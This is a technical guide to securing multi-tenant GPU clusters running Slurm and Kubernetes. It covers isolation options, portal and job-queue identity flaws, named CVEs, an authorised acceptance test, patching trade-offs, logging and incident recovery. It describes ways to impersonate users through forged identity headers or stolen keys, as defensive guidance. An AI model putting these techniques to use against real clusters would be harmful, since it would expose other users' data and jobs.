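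gVisor, an open-source sandbox from Google, puts a second kernel between the container and Linux. This kernel runs as an ordinary program and handles most of the container's requests itself, so fewer flaws in the Linux kernel are within reach. GPU programs still need the machine's NVIDIA driver, and gVisor has to pass their requests on to it. It therefore protects much less against a driver flaw than against a kernel flaw.

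Kata Containers runs each pod in a small virtual machine with its own kernel. The virtual machine gets direct control of a GPU and runs its own copy of the driver, so tenants no longer share a kernel or a GPU driver. An intruder has to break through the virtualisation software to reach the host. However, NVIDIA's *GPU Operator with Kata Containers* describes a component that reserves all of a machine's GPUs for virtual machines, so ordinary GPU containers need other machines.

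Newer versions of the operator can use DRA to run containers and full virtual machines on the same node. But the scheduler may assign the same GPU to both, in which case one fails to start. NVIDIA suggests running them on separate nodes as one way to avoid this.

Confidential computing addresses a different threat, an untrustworthy host. It encrypts a virtual machine's memory and lets the tenant verify the hardware and software before sending any keys, so someone with root on the host can't simply read the model from memory. It needs hardware that supports it, such as the combination of AMD processors and NVIDIA Hopper GPUs that NVIDIA describes. It doesn't stop hostile code that the tenant runs inside its own virtual machine, and encryption alone doesn't hide timing.

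A site can also give each tenant a separate node pool, a group of machines where only that tenant's pods may run. Kubernetes marks the machines to keep other pods off, but a pod's author can write an exception into its specification, so an admission policy must control who may use which pool. Tenants still share the API server, and an intruder can move between pools using service accounts available on every machine, as happened at Hugging Face.

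Separate clusters remove those connections as well, provided that nobody gives the clusters a common administrator credential.

| Boundary | What tenants on it still share | Main cost with GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| User namespaces | Kernel and driver | GPU pods can't use them yet |
| gVisor | Driver, and a smaller part of the kernel | Compatibility and some speed |
| Kata | Physical machine and virtualisation software | Machines reserved for virtual machines |
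| Confidential computing | Physical machine | Special hardware and key handling |
| Separate node pools | Control plane and cluster-wide software | GPUs that other tenants can't borrow |
| Separate clusters | Only what administrators connect | More administration and spare capacity |

### Who should share what

Most arguments for sharing GPUs come from companies that supply the platforms. Red Hat's *About GPU time slicing* argues that time-slicing reduces idle GPU time and lets more people work at once. AWS's *Use time-slicing with NVIDIA GPUs on Amazon EKS* recommends it for services that wait between requests. These arguments are strong when GPUs are scarce. If a team won't share a GPU because another team might spy on its work, and the GPU sits 80% idle, the organisation is paying for capacity it doesn't use.

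Security researchers argue for stronger separation between tenants. Nazaraliyev and colleagues argue that their findings cast doubt on the isolation MIG offers tenants. Their attacks and those on NVLink are laboratory demonstrations, and an intruder on a real cluster would probably look for a stolen token or a driver flaw first. Putting tenants on separate machines protects them against most driver flaws as well as these leaks. In its reply, NVIDIA assumes that operators keep untrusted tenants off a shared NVLink connection.

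The right balance depends on the level of tenancy.

| Tenants | On one GPU | On one machine | On one cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| One team that trusts its members | Time-slicing, MPS or MIG | Yes | Yes |
| Teams in one organisation | MIG | Yes, except for confidential work | Yes, with separate namespaces |
| Strangers | No | Only in separate virtual machines, and preferably not at all | Only with separate control planes |

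Within a single team, the main danger is that one person's bug stops another's work. Time-slicing is fine for experiments that people can restart, while a service with users should have its own partition or GPU. Teams in one organisation can share GPUs through MIG if administrators patch the GPU driver as promptly as the kernel. A provider that hosts strangers should rent out whole machines where it can, because separate virtual machines don't stop leaks over NVLink.

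The example cluster belongs to one organisation, so it can mix these arrangements. Four machines with seven partitions per GPU would provide 224 partitions for small models and experiments. Ten machines would provide 80 whole GPUs for larger models, and two machines, with 16 GPUs in total, would serve only confidential projects. If those projects use their GPUs only half the time, the reservation wastes the equivalent of eight GPUs, about 6% of the cluster. Administrators can lend the two machines to other teams between projects, but they should reinstall them before confidential work resumes.

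## Securing notebooks, portals and job queues

Many people who use a GPU cluster press a button on a web page instead of typing a submit command, and a service submits the job for them. To do this for all 300 users of the example cluster, the service needs the right to act as any of them, but it must handle each request using only the rights of the person who made it. A program is called a "confused deputy" when someone with fewer rights tricks it into misusing its own.

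This can go wrong in two ways. The service can accept a false identity, so that a request from the user with UID 1047 starts a job as the researcher with UID 1032. Or it can run the job under its own identity, which gives every user access to everything the service can access. Many older web gateways to research clusters ran jobs under their own identity. According to *Design philosophy?*, a thread on the forum of the Open OnDemand portal, they kept all their users' data in a single cluster account and separated the users in the gateway's own code. Because all the users share one UID, file permissions can't protect their data from each other if that code has a bug.

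### Slurm's web interface

Programs can submit and manage Slurm jobs over HTTP through the slurmrestd daemon. A client normally sends a user name and a web token, and the token works only for the user it was issued to. The submitted job runs under that user's UID, like any other Slurm job.

Unlike other tokens, those issued to root or to SlurmUser, the controller's service account, let the holder put any user's name in a request, according to SchedMD's *REST API Details*. Sites give such a token to a proxy in front of slurmrestd. The proxy checks the user's normal login, then forwards the request with the token and the user's name. Slurm can verify only the token, so if the proxy forwards a name supplied by the browser instead of the one it authenticated, any user can submit jobs as any other.

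The connection between the proxy and slurmrestd also needs protection. slurmrestd supports only unencrypted HTTP and has no defence against interception or replay, so SchedMD warns against exposing it directly to the internet. An eavesdropper on this connection could copy the proxy's token and act as any user until it expires. Running both on one machine keeps that traffic off the network. The proxy should also reject requests to act as root, SlurmUser or a Slurm administrator, and forward only the kinds of request the portal needs, since the same interface can change nodes and reservations.

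If a site doesn't need a proxy to act on users' behalf, it can give each user a token from its identity service. The administrator must choose which field of the token holds the user name. If users can edit that field in their own profiles, they can submit jobs as someone else. According to SchedMD, Slurm can also take the UID and group memberships from the token instead of looking them up. This helps when the controller has no user directory, but if the identity service has the wrong UID for a user, that user's jobs will run under the wrong account.

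### Open OnDemand

Open OnDemand gives users a file browser, a job form, remote desktops and notebooks in a web browser. Prout and colleagues call it the most widely used portal for HPC systems. An Apache web server checks the login, maps the person to a local account, and starts a separate NGINX server under that person's UID. Jobs submitted from this server belong to the user. Open OnDemand's security page lists running a separate server for each user as a main advantage, because the operating system limits what each server can open.

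A portal's access control depends on mapping each login to the right local account. Open OnDemand's *Setup User Mapping*, which covers an older version, describes a default that uses the authenticated name as the local account name. This is safe if both names come from the same directory. If a site accepts logins from several universities, two people with the username "jsmith" could end up in the same account.

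When Apache passed a user's request from the portal to a program on a compute node, it also forwarded sensitive login headers. According to NVD's *CVE-2025-66029 Detail*, a malicious user could run a web server on a compute node and record the headers of anyone who opened it through the portal. Version 4.1 of the portal removes these headers by default, which broke at least one web terminal that relied on them. In the forum thread *The ttyd not working in OOD 4.1.1*, someone helping the affected site traced the fault to the new setting and advised letting one header through again. That should repair the terminal, but it would also let any other user's server receive that header.

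Before version 4.2.3, Open OnDemand supplied a predictable default passphrase for OpenID Connect, a common single sign-on protocol (CVE-2026-55171). The login module encrypts session data with this passphrase, so a guessable one weakens authentication. Version 4.2.3 has no default. If an administrator upgrades without setting a passphrase, Apache keeps running on its old configuration and the site stays vulnerable, with no sign of the problem except in the logs.

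Version 4.2.5 fixed a more serious flaw that let crafted file-transfer requests run commands on the web node. If those commands ran in the user's own NGINX server, they had only that user's rights, and the separate servers would have limited the damage. The flaw would still have given shell access to users whom the site had limited to the web interface.

Open OnDemand's next security fix, version 4.2.6, stops certain files from running JavaScript in the file browser, where a script could act with the rights of whoever opened the file. Paying subscribers to the project's support programme already have it, and everyone else is due to get it on 10 December 2026. The project has published a manual workaround for sites that have to wait, which SchedMD did not do for its embargoed Slurm patches.

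### JupyterHub

JupyterHub starts a notebook server for each user who logs in. On a Slurm cluster, the batchspawner add-on can submit that server as a job. The job should run under the user's UID, so the hub needs permission to submit jobs on users' behalf.

Running the whole hub as root is the simplest way to grant that permission and the most dangerous. A narrower arrangement uses sudo, the Linux tool for running commands as another user. In *Using batchspawner while not running as root*, a site let the hub's account run only the submit, cancel and status commands, and only as members of its student group. The protection comes mostly from the limit on users, because a submitted script can contain anything. An intruder who controls the hub can still run any code as any student in the group, but can't become root or an administrator unless someone adds those accounts to the group. Determined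 AI's *HPC Launcher Security Considerations* describes a machine-learning platform that submits Slurm jobs in much the same way, except that its default sudo rule covered all users, including root. A site should replace that default before it opens the platform to anyone.

A careful sudo rule doesn't help if the hub misidentifies the user. NVD's *CVE-2026-33175 Detail* concerns sites that used Auth0, a commercial login service, and took the e-mail address as the user name. JupyterHub's login add-on accepted unverified addresses, so someone could register with a colleague's address and possibly take over that colleague's account. The hub would then have started a notebook with the colleague's files, and Slurm would have recorded the job as legitimate.

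JupyterHub (2026) released the fix to everyone at the same time and published the full advisory a week later. Anyone who compared the old and new code could work out the flaw during that week, but no site had to pay for early access. Sites should install the update and use a permanent identifier as the user name, because people change their e-mail addresses and organisations sometimes reassign old ones.

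A request can also come from a user's account without the user's consent. GitLab's *CVE-2026-40864* (2026) describes how a malicious web page could make a logged-in user's browser submit forms to JupyterHub. The attacker could start the victim's notebook server but not open it. An attacker with an account on the same hub and permission to share a server could also make the victim accept access to the attacker's server, and could then read anything the victim typed there.

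### The portal at MIT Lincoln Laboratory

The MIT SuperCloud portal keeps the user's identity attached to a request from the browser to the notebook. Prout and colleagues describe the path.

1. The researcher logs in. From then on, the Apache process that handles her requests takes on her UID for every call to the operating system, so she can do nothing through the portal that she couldn't do over SSH.
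2. She starts a notebook. A script running as her submits it to Slurm, and the job runs under UID 1032.
3. When she opens the notebook, the portal finds out who owns the program at that node and port. It forwards her only if she owns the program or belongs to its primary group, the same rule that the laboratory's user-based firewall applies.
4. The notebook also demands a random token. The portal fetches it by connecting to the node with her own SSH key.

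The third step would have blocked the header theft in Open OnDemand in most cases. If a visitor followed a link to someone else's server, the portal would have refused the request before sending any headers, unless the visitor and the server's owner shared the relevant group.

The laboratory decided against JupyterHub because it would have been a second service with the right to impersonate users, and staff would have had to vet its code and follow its security announcements for as long as it ran. But the portal has that right too, so a bug in its login or in the customised Apache module would be as serious as one in JupyterHub. The fourth step also needs a private key that works without anyone typing a passphrase. The 2020 intruders looked for such keys, so this one should work only inside the cluster.

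The checks add little delay. The Jupyter page loaded in 4.5 seconds through the portal and 3.4 seconds directly, a difference that users accepted. Most sites can't maintain their own Apache module, though. The closest alternative for them is Open OnDemand with header removal turned on. The laboratory has also published the firewall plug-ins for Apache that perform the ownership check.

### Kubeflow and Argo

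Kubernetes services face the same problem, and the user's identity also normally isn't carried past submission, because a pod runs under a service account. A Slurm job ends up running under the user's own UID.

Kubeflow gives each user a profile, which is a namespace with its own permissions and service accounts. The gateway checks the login and writes the user's e-mail address into the kubeflow-userid request header, which the components behind it read to decide which namespaces the user may use. As with slurmrestd, this identity is reliable only if the request came through a trusted path, because a pod that can reach a component directly can write any address into the header. The components should therefore accept the header only from the gateway. Administrators enforce this through Istio, the networking layer Kubeflow uses to authenticate connections between its components.

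The notebook runs under a service account that everyone in the profile shares. If the researcher adds a colleague as a contributor, the colleague's notebooks get the same rights as hers, and the API server logs requests from both under the same account. A profile therefore suits one person or one close team, and teams that shouldn't read each other's data need separate profiles.

Argo Workflows runs a series of steps, each in its own pod, under the service account specified in the workflow, or the namespace's default account if none is specified. Argo's web server can authenticate people in three ways. In "client" mode, each person presents a Kubernetes token and has only that token's rights. With single sign-on, the server can match a person's groups to a service account. In "server" mode, every request uses the server's own account, so anyone who can open the page has the same rights as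 the server. Server mode was the default until version 3.0, so administrators who upgrade an old installation should check that it isn't still set in the startup settings.

Even in client mode, a user with permission to create workflows can specify any service account in the namespace, as can a user with permission to create pods. An admission policy has to restrict this choice. It has to inspect the workflow as well as its pods, because Argo's controller creates the pods and is therefore the requester in their admission requests, not the user who submitted the workflow.

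### Kueue and Volcano

Batch queues decide when a job starts, and some also decide where. Kueue holds a job back until its team has enough quota. Kubernetes' ordinary controllers then create the pods, which run under the service account named in the job's description. Volcano has its own scheduler and job type, and its own controller creates the pods. Neither queue narrows the job's rights. Permission to create Volcano jobs is therefore as powerful as permission to create pods, but a reviewer who searches the RBAC rules only for the word "pods" would miss it.

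In Kueue, users write the queue's name into the job, so anyone who can submit jobs in a namespace can use any queue open to that namespace. A user who names another team's queue usually takes GPU time from that team rather than data. Teams with separate quotas therefore need separate namespaces. Kueue also ignores jobs that name no queue unless the administrator configures it to manage them, so users can otherwise bypass the queue by leaving the name out.

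The risk is greater when Kueue sends jobs to other clusters, because the central cluster stores a credential for each of them and uses it to create jobs there. The receiving cluster can't tell who submitted a job, so it applies its RBAC rules to Kueue's credential. That credential should be able to create jobs only in the namespaces meant for those jobs, and administrators should guard it as closely as the access broker's credential at Hugging Face should have been guarded.

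### Slurm inside Kubernetes

Slinky, SchedMD's set of tools for combining Slurm and Kubernetes, includes an operator that runs Slurm's daemons as pods. Users still submit jobs under their own UIDs, but Slurm's authentication key and the key that signs its JSON Web Tokens are stored as Kubernetes secrets. The operator manages the cluster through slurmrestd.

Two independent permission systems then govern the same machines. A Kubernetes administrator with no Slurm privileges can read either key and impersonate any of the 300 users. Someone allowed to open a shell in the controller's pod can do the same without permission to read secrets. Only the Kubernetes audit log could show who had read the key, and a site has to turn it on in advance.

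Node daemons that run in pods need extra kernel privileges to confine the jobs they start. A user who becomes root inside one of these pods is therefore closer to gaining root on the machine and reaching its other pods than an intruder in an ordinary pod would be.

A site that runs Slinky should put Slurm in its own namespace, keep other tenants' pods off Slurm's machines and treat everyone who can read secrets or open shells in that namespace as a Slurm administrator. If that includes many more people than should have root on the cluster, the permissions are too broad. The example organisation already has two separate clusters and little reason to merge them. The best reason to use Slinky is to move GPUs between training and serving as demand changes, so a site that rarely does this would take on the extra risk for little benefit.

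### A test for any submission service

An administrator can check any of these services with two test accounts, A and B, and a file that only B can read. She logs in as A, submits a job that names B, and has the job report its identity and try to open the file.

| Service | Where to name B | Identity the job should report |
|---|---|---|
| slurmrestd | The user-name header | A's UID, or no job at all |
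| Open OnDemand, JupyterHub | A field that A can edit in the login service's profile | A's UID |
| Kubeflow | The identity header | A service account in A's profile, or no job at all |
| Argo, Kueue, Volcano | B's service account or namespace in the job's description | An account A may use, or no job at all |

An administrator can test whether a service verifies identity by logging in as user A and submitting a job with a header that names user B. The job tries to open a file that only B can read and reports the account it runs under. If it opens the file, the service accepted the false name. If it reports the service's own account, every user has that account's rights. The administrator should run the test once through the proxy and once from a job or pod inside the cluster that contacts the service directly, because the proxy may correct a forged header that the service would otherwise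 accept.

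## Testing, patching and recovering a cluster

The two accounts used to test a submission service can also be used to test the rest of the cluster. Many controls fail without visible symptoms, so someone has to check them.

### An acceptance test for an ordinary account

The tester needs written permission from the cluster's owner that names the dates, machines and accounts, because several checks look like the start of an intrusion. She works as account A. Account B belongs to another team and owns a planted file, a running job and a pod for her to test against, so she never has to touch a real user's data. If an attempt succeeds when it should have failed, she records it and goes no further.

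| Area | Check | Result on a sound cluster | What a different result means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slurm | List the queue and last month's jobs | Only A's jobs | Everyone can read job names and paths; if only old jobs appear, the accounting service lacks the privacy setting |
| Slurm | Log in to a compute node where A has no job | Refusal | Someone with a stolen login can work next to any job |
| Slurm | Request one GPU and count those the job can open | One | Slurm isn't restricting devices |
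| Slurm | List the processes on a login node | Only A's processes | Users can read secrets in one another's commands |
| Slurm | View the permissions of the MUNGE key file without opening it | Only MUNGE's account can read it | Other accounts may be able to impersonate every user |
| Storage | Open B's planted file | Refusal | File permissions or group memberships are too loose |
| Storage | Look up A's rights to a shared dataset | Read only | A can alter what other people train on |
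| Storage | View how the node mounts home directories | Linux ignores set-UID, the setting behind the 2020 backdoor | A program left there could give its user root |
| Kubernetes | Contact the API server from outside the organisation | No connection | A stolen token may work from anywhere |
| Kubernetes | Ask which rights A has in B's namespace | None beyond the defaults | A binding reaches too far |
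| Kubernetes | Submit a privileged pod as a dry run, which creates nothing | Rejection | A could probably become root on a machine |
| Kubernetes | From a pod, try to reach the metadata service and B's pod | No answer from either | A network policy is missing or has no effect |
| Kubernetes | Start a pod that requests no GPU and list its GPUs | None | Pods can get GPUs that Kubernetes didn't assign |

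The checks on compute nodes should run as a short job on each of the 64 nodes, since a repaired node may have come back with old settings. Ordinary users can't see which patches are missing or who holds the administrators' keys, so the administrators have to check those themselves.

The test can also check the monitoring if the tester tells the administrators when she ran her checks and they look for those checks in the logs. Elastic, which sells security monitoring, recommends alerts for unusual permission queries and refused requests, so the Kubernetes checks should leave traces. If the administrators can't find any, the site would probably miss an intruder doing the same things.

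### What the published checklists cover

The Center for Internet Security (CIS) publishes widely used lists of secure settings. CIS (2026) announced version 2.0.1 of its Kubernetes Benchmark in June for Kubernetes 1.34 and 1.35, although Kubernetes 1.36 was already out by then.

The benchmark checks a cluster's settings as an administrator would see them. Tenable's *CIS Kubernetes v2.0.1 L1 Worker Node* (2026), a version for automated scanning, contains about 25 checks for each machine that runs pods. Most concern how the kubelet authenticates callers and who owns its files. Tenable lists about 93 more checks for the control plane. A scanner can run these much faster than a person could, and it finds faults that the acceptance test would miss, such as a readable private key on the API server's machine.

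The scanner is less useful for checking permissions, because it can't determine who needs them. Mirantis' *Kubernetes policies* shows "Warn" for the checks on who may read secrets, create pods or impersonate others, leaving the administrator to decide. Managed services limit the scan further. Kubermatic's *Benchmark on Kubernetes 1.35.2 with KKP 2.30.5* covers only the worker machines, because customers can't access the control plane's machines, and it uses an older edition of the benchmark.

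The other standard reference is the *Kubernetes Hardening Guide* (2022), by the US security agencies NSA and CISA. Its current version, 1.2, is more than four years old and still includes a template for Pod Security Policies, which Kubernetes has since removed. Its advice on logs, network separation and updates is less outdated, and unlike a list of settings, the guide explains the reasons for each measure.

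Neither the CIS checks nor the guide covers GPUs. A cluster could pass every CIS check while one tenant's model weights remain in GPU memory, where the next tenant could read them. According to the guide, cryptocurrency mining appears as a sudden spike in resource use, but a training cluster's GPUs are busy all the time, so mining might not cause a noticeable spike.

Both references also assume that a cluster runs known applications. NSA and CISA advise recording each pod's normal behaviour and investigating departures from it, but a researcher's pod may have no normal behaviour to record because she changes the program every day. Their guide also recommends read-only container filesystems, which get in the way of users who install packages as they work. Neither reference includes a check that a UID inside a container matches a person on the shared filesystem. NIST's draft HPC overlay covers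 more of this, including GPU clearing, so a research site should start with it and use the CIS list for the Kubernetes components.

### What it costs to empty a cluster

Updating a node's kernel, GPU driver or storage software usually requires stopping the jobs on that node. The traditional method is to drain the whole cluster, which means starting no new jobs and waiting for the running ones to end.

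Suppose the example cluster allows jobs of up to seven days and all 512 GPUs are busy when the drain begins. If the jobs' remaining times are spread evenly between zero and seven days, a GPU runs for another 3.5 days on average, then is idle for 3.5 days until the last job ends. If no short jobs fill the gaps, the drain wastes 512 × 3.5 × 24 = 43,008 GPU-hours before installation begins.

Draining the cluster once a year loses about 1% of its capacity, while draining it every month loses 11.5%. Few managers would accept the monthly loss to fix flaws that nobody is known to have exploited. Bath's week-long jobs were one reason it updated only once a year.

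Old hardware and software add to the delay, because a team that expects trouble with an update has another reason to put it off. According to Davenport, the company that had assembled Bath's cluster had gone into liquidation, and the administrator ran into technical difficulties with the filesystem, which came from a different supplier, when trying to install a newer operating system.

### Updating without a full drain

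In a rolling update, administrators update each node as soon as its own jobs end and then return it to service. A node that runs one job loses almost no time waiting, but a shared node with eight single-GPU jobs has to wait for the last one to finish. If the jobs' remaining times are spread evenly over a week, each GPU on the shared node sits idle for an average of 65 hours. If the example cluster has eight shared nodes and the other 56 run one job at a time, the total idle time is about 4,180 GPU-hours, a tenth of the idle time in a full drain.

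| Method | GPU-hours lost | Longest wait before a node gets the update |
|---|---|---|
| Full drain, seven-day jobs | 43,008 | 7 days |
| Full drain, one-day jobs | 6,144 | 1 day |
| Rolling update, seven-day jobs | About 4,180 | 7 days |
| Rolling update, one-day jobs | About 600 | 1 day |
| Stop all jobs, which save a checkpoint every four hours | 1,024 | None |

These figures leave out the update itself. If it takes an hour per node, it adds 512 GPU-hours to each row.

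Rolling updates save GPU time but don't remove the vulnerability sooner. An attacker can exploit the flaw on any node that hasn't been updated, and root on one node is enough to read the MUNGE key. Rolling updates also require old and new versions to work together. SchedMD fixed two compatibility bugs in Slurm 26.05.1. One affected jobs that had kept running through an upgrade from an older release, and the other could cause a crash when a launch command and a node daemon came from different releases. Sites evidently upgrade with jobs running, but a cautious site would use rolling updates for small security fixes and clear the cluster of jobs before jumping several releases.

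Shorter job limits make every method faster, but they also waste GPU time on restarts. If all the GPUs work on week-long training runs, and each run loses 15 minutes whenever it stops and reloads its checkpoint, a one-day limit adds six restarts a week. These waste 1.5 hours per GPU each week, or about 40,000 GPU-hours a year across the cluster. The shorter limit saves 36,864 GPU-hours per full drain, so it saves time overall only if the site drains the cluster at least twice a year. With rolling updates it saves much less. A better compromise is to set a one-day limit only on the eight shared nodes, where waiting does the most harm.

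Paired head nodes, like those on Bath's new cluster, let staff run the acceptance test on the updated login and scheduling machines before users switch to them, and switch back if something breaks. The example cluster has two login nodes but would need a second controller. The compute nodes would still need a rolling update. Paired head nodes save little GPU time directly, because running jobs continue while a controller is down for two hours and only about 1% of week-long jobs would end in that time. They save the full 43,008 GPU-hours if the site would otherwise drain the cluster as a precaution.

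If attackers are already exploiting a flaw, the option in the last row of the table is best. Stopping a job that has no checkpoints wastes all its work, an average of 3.5 days in this example, compared with an average of two hours for a job that saves its state every four hours. Sites that require regular checkpoints can therefore patch in an emergency with less waste than an orderly drain would cause.

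NSA and CISA suggest moving services off one machine at a time in the Kubernetes cluster. This works for model servers if the cluster keeps eight of its 128 GPUs free to receive them.

### How long distributions take

A site that installs Slurm from its Linux distribution also has to wait for the distribution to release a fix. SchedMD patches only its newest branches, and distributions often ship older ones, so their maintainers have to adapt each fix to the older code.

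| Flaws | SchedMD's fix | Debian | Ubuntu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three flaws from December 2023 | December 2023 | Debian 12: 28 January 2024 | 22.04: 6 May 2026 |
| Coordinator's promotion to administrator | 7 May 2025 | Debian 11: still vulnerable in June 2026 | 22.04 and 24.04: 6 May 2026 |
| Flaws from September 2026 | 2 September 2026 | Debian 13: package dated 7 September; Debian 12: still vulnerable to the sbcast flaw on 24 November | 22.04, 24.04 and 26.04: database flaw awaiting evaluation on 4 September |

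Distributions can differ widely in how quickly they patch the same flaws. Debian's *DSA-5609-1* (2024) announced fixes for the December 2023 flaws within weeks. Ubuntu's *USN-8236-1* (2026) arrived more than two years later, although one of the flaws might have let an attacker run code. The same notice announced a fix for the coordinator flaw, one day short of a year after SchedMD fixed it. According to Ubuntu's page on that flaw, Ubuntu 25.04 reached end of life without the fix.

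Ubuntu supplies these fixes through its Ubuntu Pro subscription, which is free for up to five machines. The example cluster has 67 Slurm machines, so the free tier would not cover it. Ubuntu advertises that Pro reduces the average exposure to a flaw from 98 days to one day, but that average gives little reassurance to a site that runs Slurm.

Old releases aren't always patched last, so an administrator can't predict from a release's age whether a fix will come. Two weeks before the May notice, Ubuntu's *USN-8197-1* (2026) announced a fix for a flaw in the Slurm packages of Ubuntu 14.04, 16.04 and 18.04 that might let users run code as root.

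Debian 12 has the most worrying gap in fixes for the September 2026 flaws. In late November, Debian's tracker still listed it as vulnerable to the skipped credential check in sbcast, and Debian's *CVE-2026-65108* also lists it as vulnerable to the memory error in the step process. Ubuntu's entry for the database flaw dates from two days after SchedMD's release, so its "needs evaluation" status may be out of date. As with Red Hat's MUNGE fix, administrators should compare the full package version, because Debian 13's repaired package is still numbered 24.11.5.

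A site with many users should build its own Slurm packages from a branch that SchedMD still maintains. Its staff then have to follow SchedMD's announcements and build each update, but they can install a fix within days. Debian 12 ships a version of Slurm from 2022, so a site using that version has to upgrade across several releases the first time, and probably has to clear the cluster of jobs beforehand.

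### Records that reveal an intrusion

Unpatched periods are unavoidable, so administrators need records that would show whether anyone used them.

| Record | What can reveal an intruder | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Kubernetes audit log | Bursts of secret reads, token requests, privileged pods, repeated refusals | What a program does inside its container, or who is really using a service account |
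| Slurm accounting | Jobs at odd hours, on unusual nodes or unknown to their owner | Whether the owner submitted the job, what it did, or anything started outside Slurm |
| Login records | New addresses, impossible travel, one address using several accounts | Whether the person is the account's owner, or what happened after the login |
| GPU use without a matching job | Programs that someone started outside the scheduler | Mining inside an ordinary job, or an intruder who uses no GPU |

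NSA and CISA note that Kubernetes does not log API requests until an administrator writes an audit policy. They recommend recording only who accessed a secret and when, because more detailed entries would copy the secret into the log.

One suggested alarm, for requests to create a pod that come from another pod's address, needs adjusting for AI clusters. Such a request can mean that an intruder is inside, but operators, notebooks and workflow tools also create pods this way all day. The administrator needs a list of the service accounts that normally do so, and an alert for any other account that does.

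Elastic similarly recommends watching for dataset workers that start a command shell or a download tool. This is a good alarm for a worker with one fixed task, but it would be useless on a Slurm node, where researchers constantly start both.

The audit log and the machines' own records cover different parts of an attack. Elastic notes that when hostile code runs in a worker, its actions can appear under a legitimate service account. The audit log may then show an authorised account reading a secret, while only the machine's process records show that a dataset loader started the program that requested it. Elastic also describes signs of an automated attacker, such as repeating an action that has already succeeded or following a skilled step with a malformed command. These signs help to interpret an alert, but they are too common among ordinary users to be used to trigger one.

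A monitoring program can detect GPU use outside Slurm jobs by comparing the processes on each GPU with Slurm's list of running jobs every minute. It should allow a short delay after each job for the clean-up script to run. A mismatch is often a leftover process, which is also worth finding. An intruder with root on the node can falsify the readings, so it is useful to check for unexplained power consumption as well.

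An intruder with root access can erase or change any log on that machine, as the 2020 intruders did. Every machine should therefore send its logs immediately to a server outside the cluster. NSA and CISA recommend giving the sender permission only to add entries, so an intruder can't delete earlier ones. The logs also need to go back far enough, since a site that kept only 30 days of them would have lost the beginning of the 2020 intrusions. The sample configuration in the NSA and CISA guide keeps audit logs for five years.

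### The order of recovery

The first step is to isolate the intruder. If the intruder has only one user's login, administrators can lock the account and cancel its jobs. If there is any sign that the intruder has root access on one of the 67 Slurm machines, administrators have to treat the whole Slurm cluster as compromised, because its machines share a key. They should block connections in both directions at the network equipment, which the intruder probably doesn't control, and leave the machines switched on.

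**The team should preserve evidence before changing anything.** A restart erases a machine's memory, and on a diskless node it erases almost everything. The team can't copy 64 nodes in full, so it should copy the memory and disks of the controller, the login nodes and the first few compute nodes with suspicious activity. NSA and CISA suggest automatically evicting a pod that shows signs of intrusion, but Kubernetes' built-in logs for that pod can disappear with it. Cutting off the pod's network access stops most of the harm and keeps the evidence. One person should keep a list of what the team has handed over and to whom. At Bath, the national response team asked for many details a second time, which angered people who were already overworked.

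The team should replace keys starting with those that give the most access. It should revoke the old keys immediately, create the new ones on a clean machine and install them only on rebuilt machines, because an intruder who still controls a machine can steal any new key installed on it.

| Order | Keys | What a thief could reach |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Identity-signing keys, administrators' logins, credentials that several clusters accept | Almost everything |
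| 2 | The MUNGE or auth/slurm key and the key for Slurm's web tokens | The jobs and files of all 300 users |
| 3 | Cloud keys, service account tokens and other Kubernetes secrets | One service or team, if its permissions are narrow |
| 4 | Users' passwords and SSH keys | One person's files, and that person's accounts elsewhere |

A password that also opens the organisation's e-mail belongs higher on the list. Users who have lost access to that e-mail need another way to get instructions. Bath wrote to such users at their private addresses.

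Administrators should rebuild compromised machines from clean images, because removing the malicious files an investigator has found leaves the ones nobody found. Hugging Face rebuilt its compromised machines for this reason. The image should predate the earliest sign of the intrusion, by a wide margin if possible. An old image lacks recent security fixes, so administrators have to patch it before they reconnect anything. If nobody can date the break-in, building a new image from the distributor's signed packages is safer. A site should practise the rebuild on one node beforehand, including the storage software, to check that the parts still work together.

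Reinstalling every node does not undo an intruder's changes to **the shared filesystem**. The team should mount it read-only on a clean machine, with set-UID programs disabled, and search first for files that can run code or grant access: set-UID programs, added SSH keys, login scripts, shared Python environments and checkpoints in the pickle format. Root can forge a file's modification date, so comparing files with an earlier snapshot or a list of checksums is more reliable than searching for recent changes. Reading a petabyte at 10 GB per second takes about 28 hours, so the team can reopen the cluster sooner by checking home directories and shared software first and keeping each large dataset unavailable until someone has compared it with its published checksums.

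The full report to partner sites comes last, but the team should warn them within hours, because stolen SSH keys work elsewhere as soon as the intruder copies them. The team should telephone the centres where its users have accounts and give them the affected user names, the suspected dates and the addresses the intruder used. Fingerprints of malicious files can follow when the investigators have them. Davenport calls for a national rethink of emergency communications between British centres. In the meantime, a site can keep a printed list of its partners' telephone numbers.
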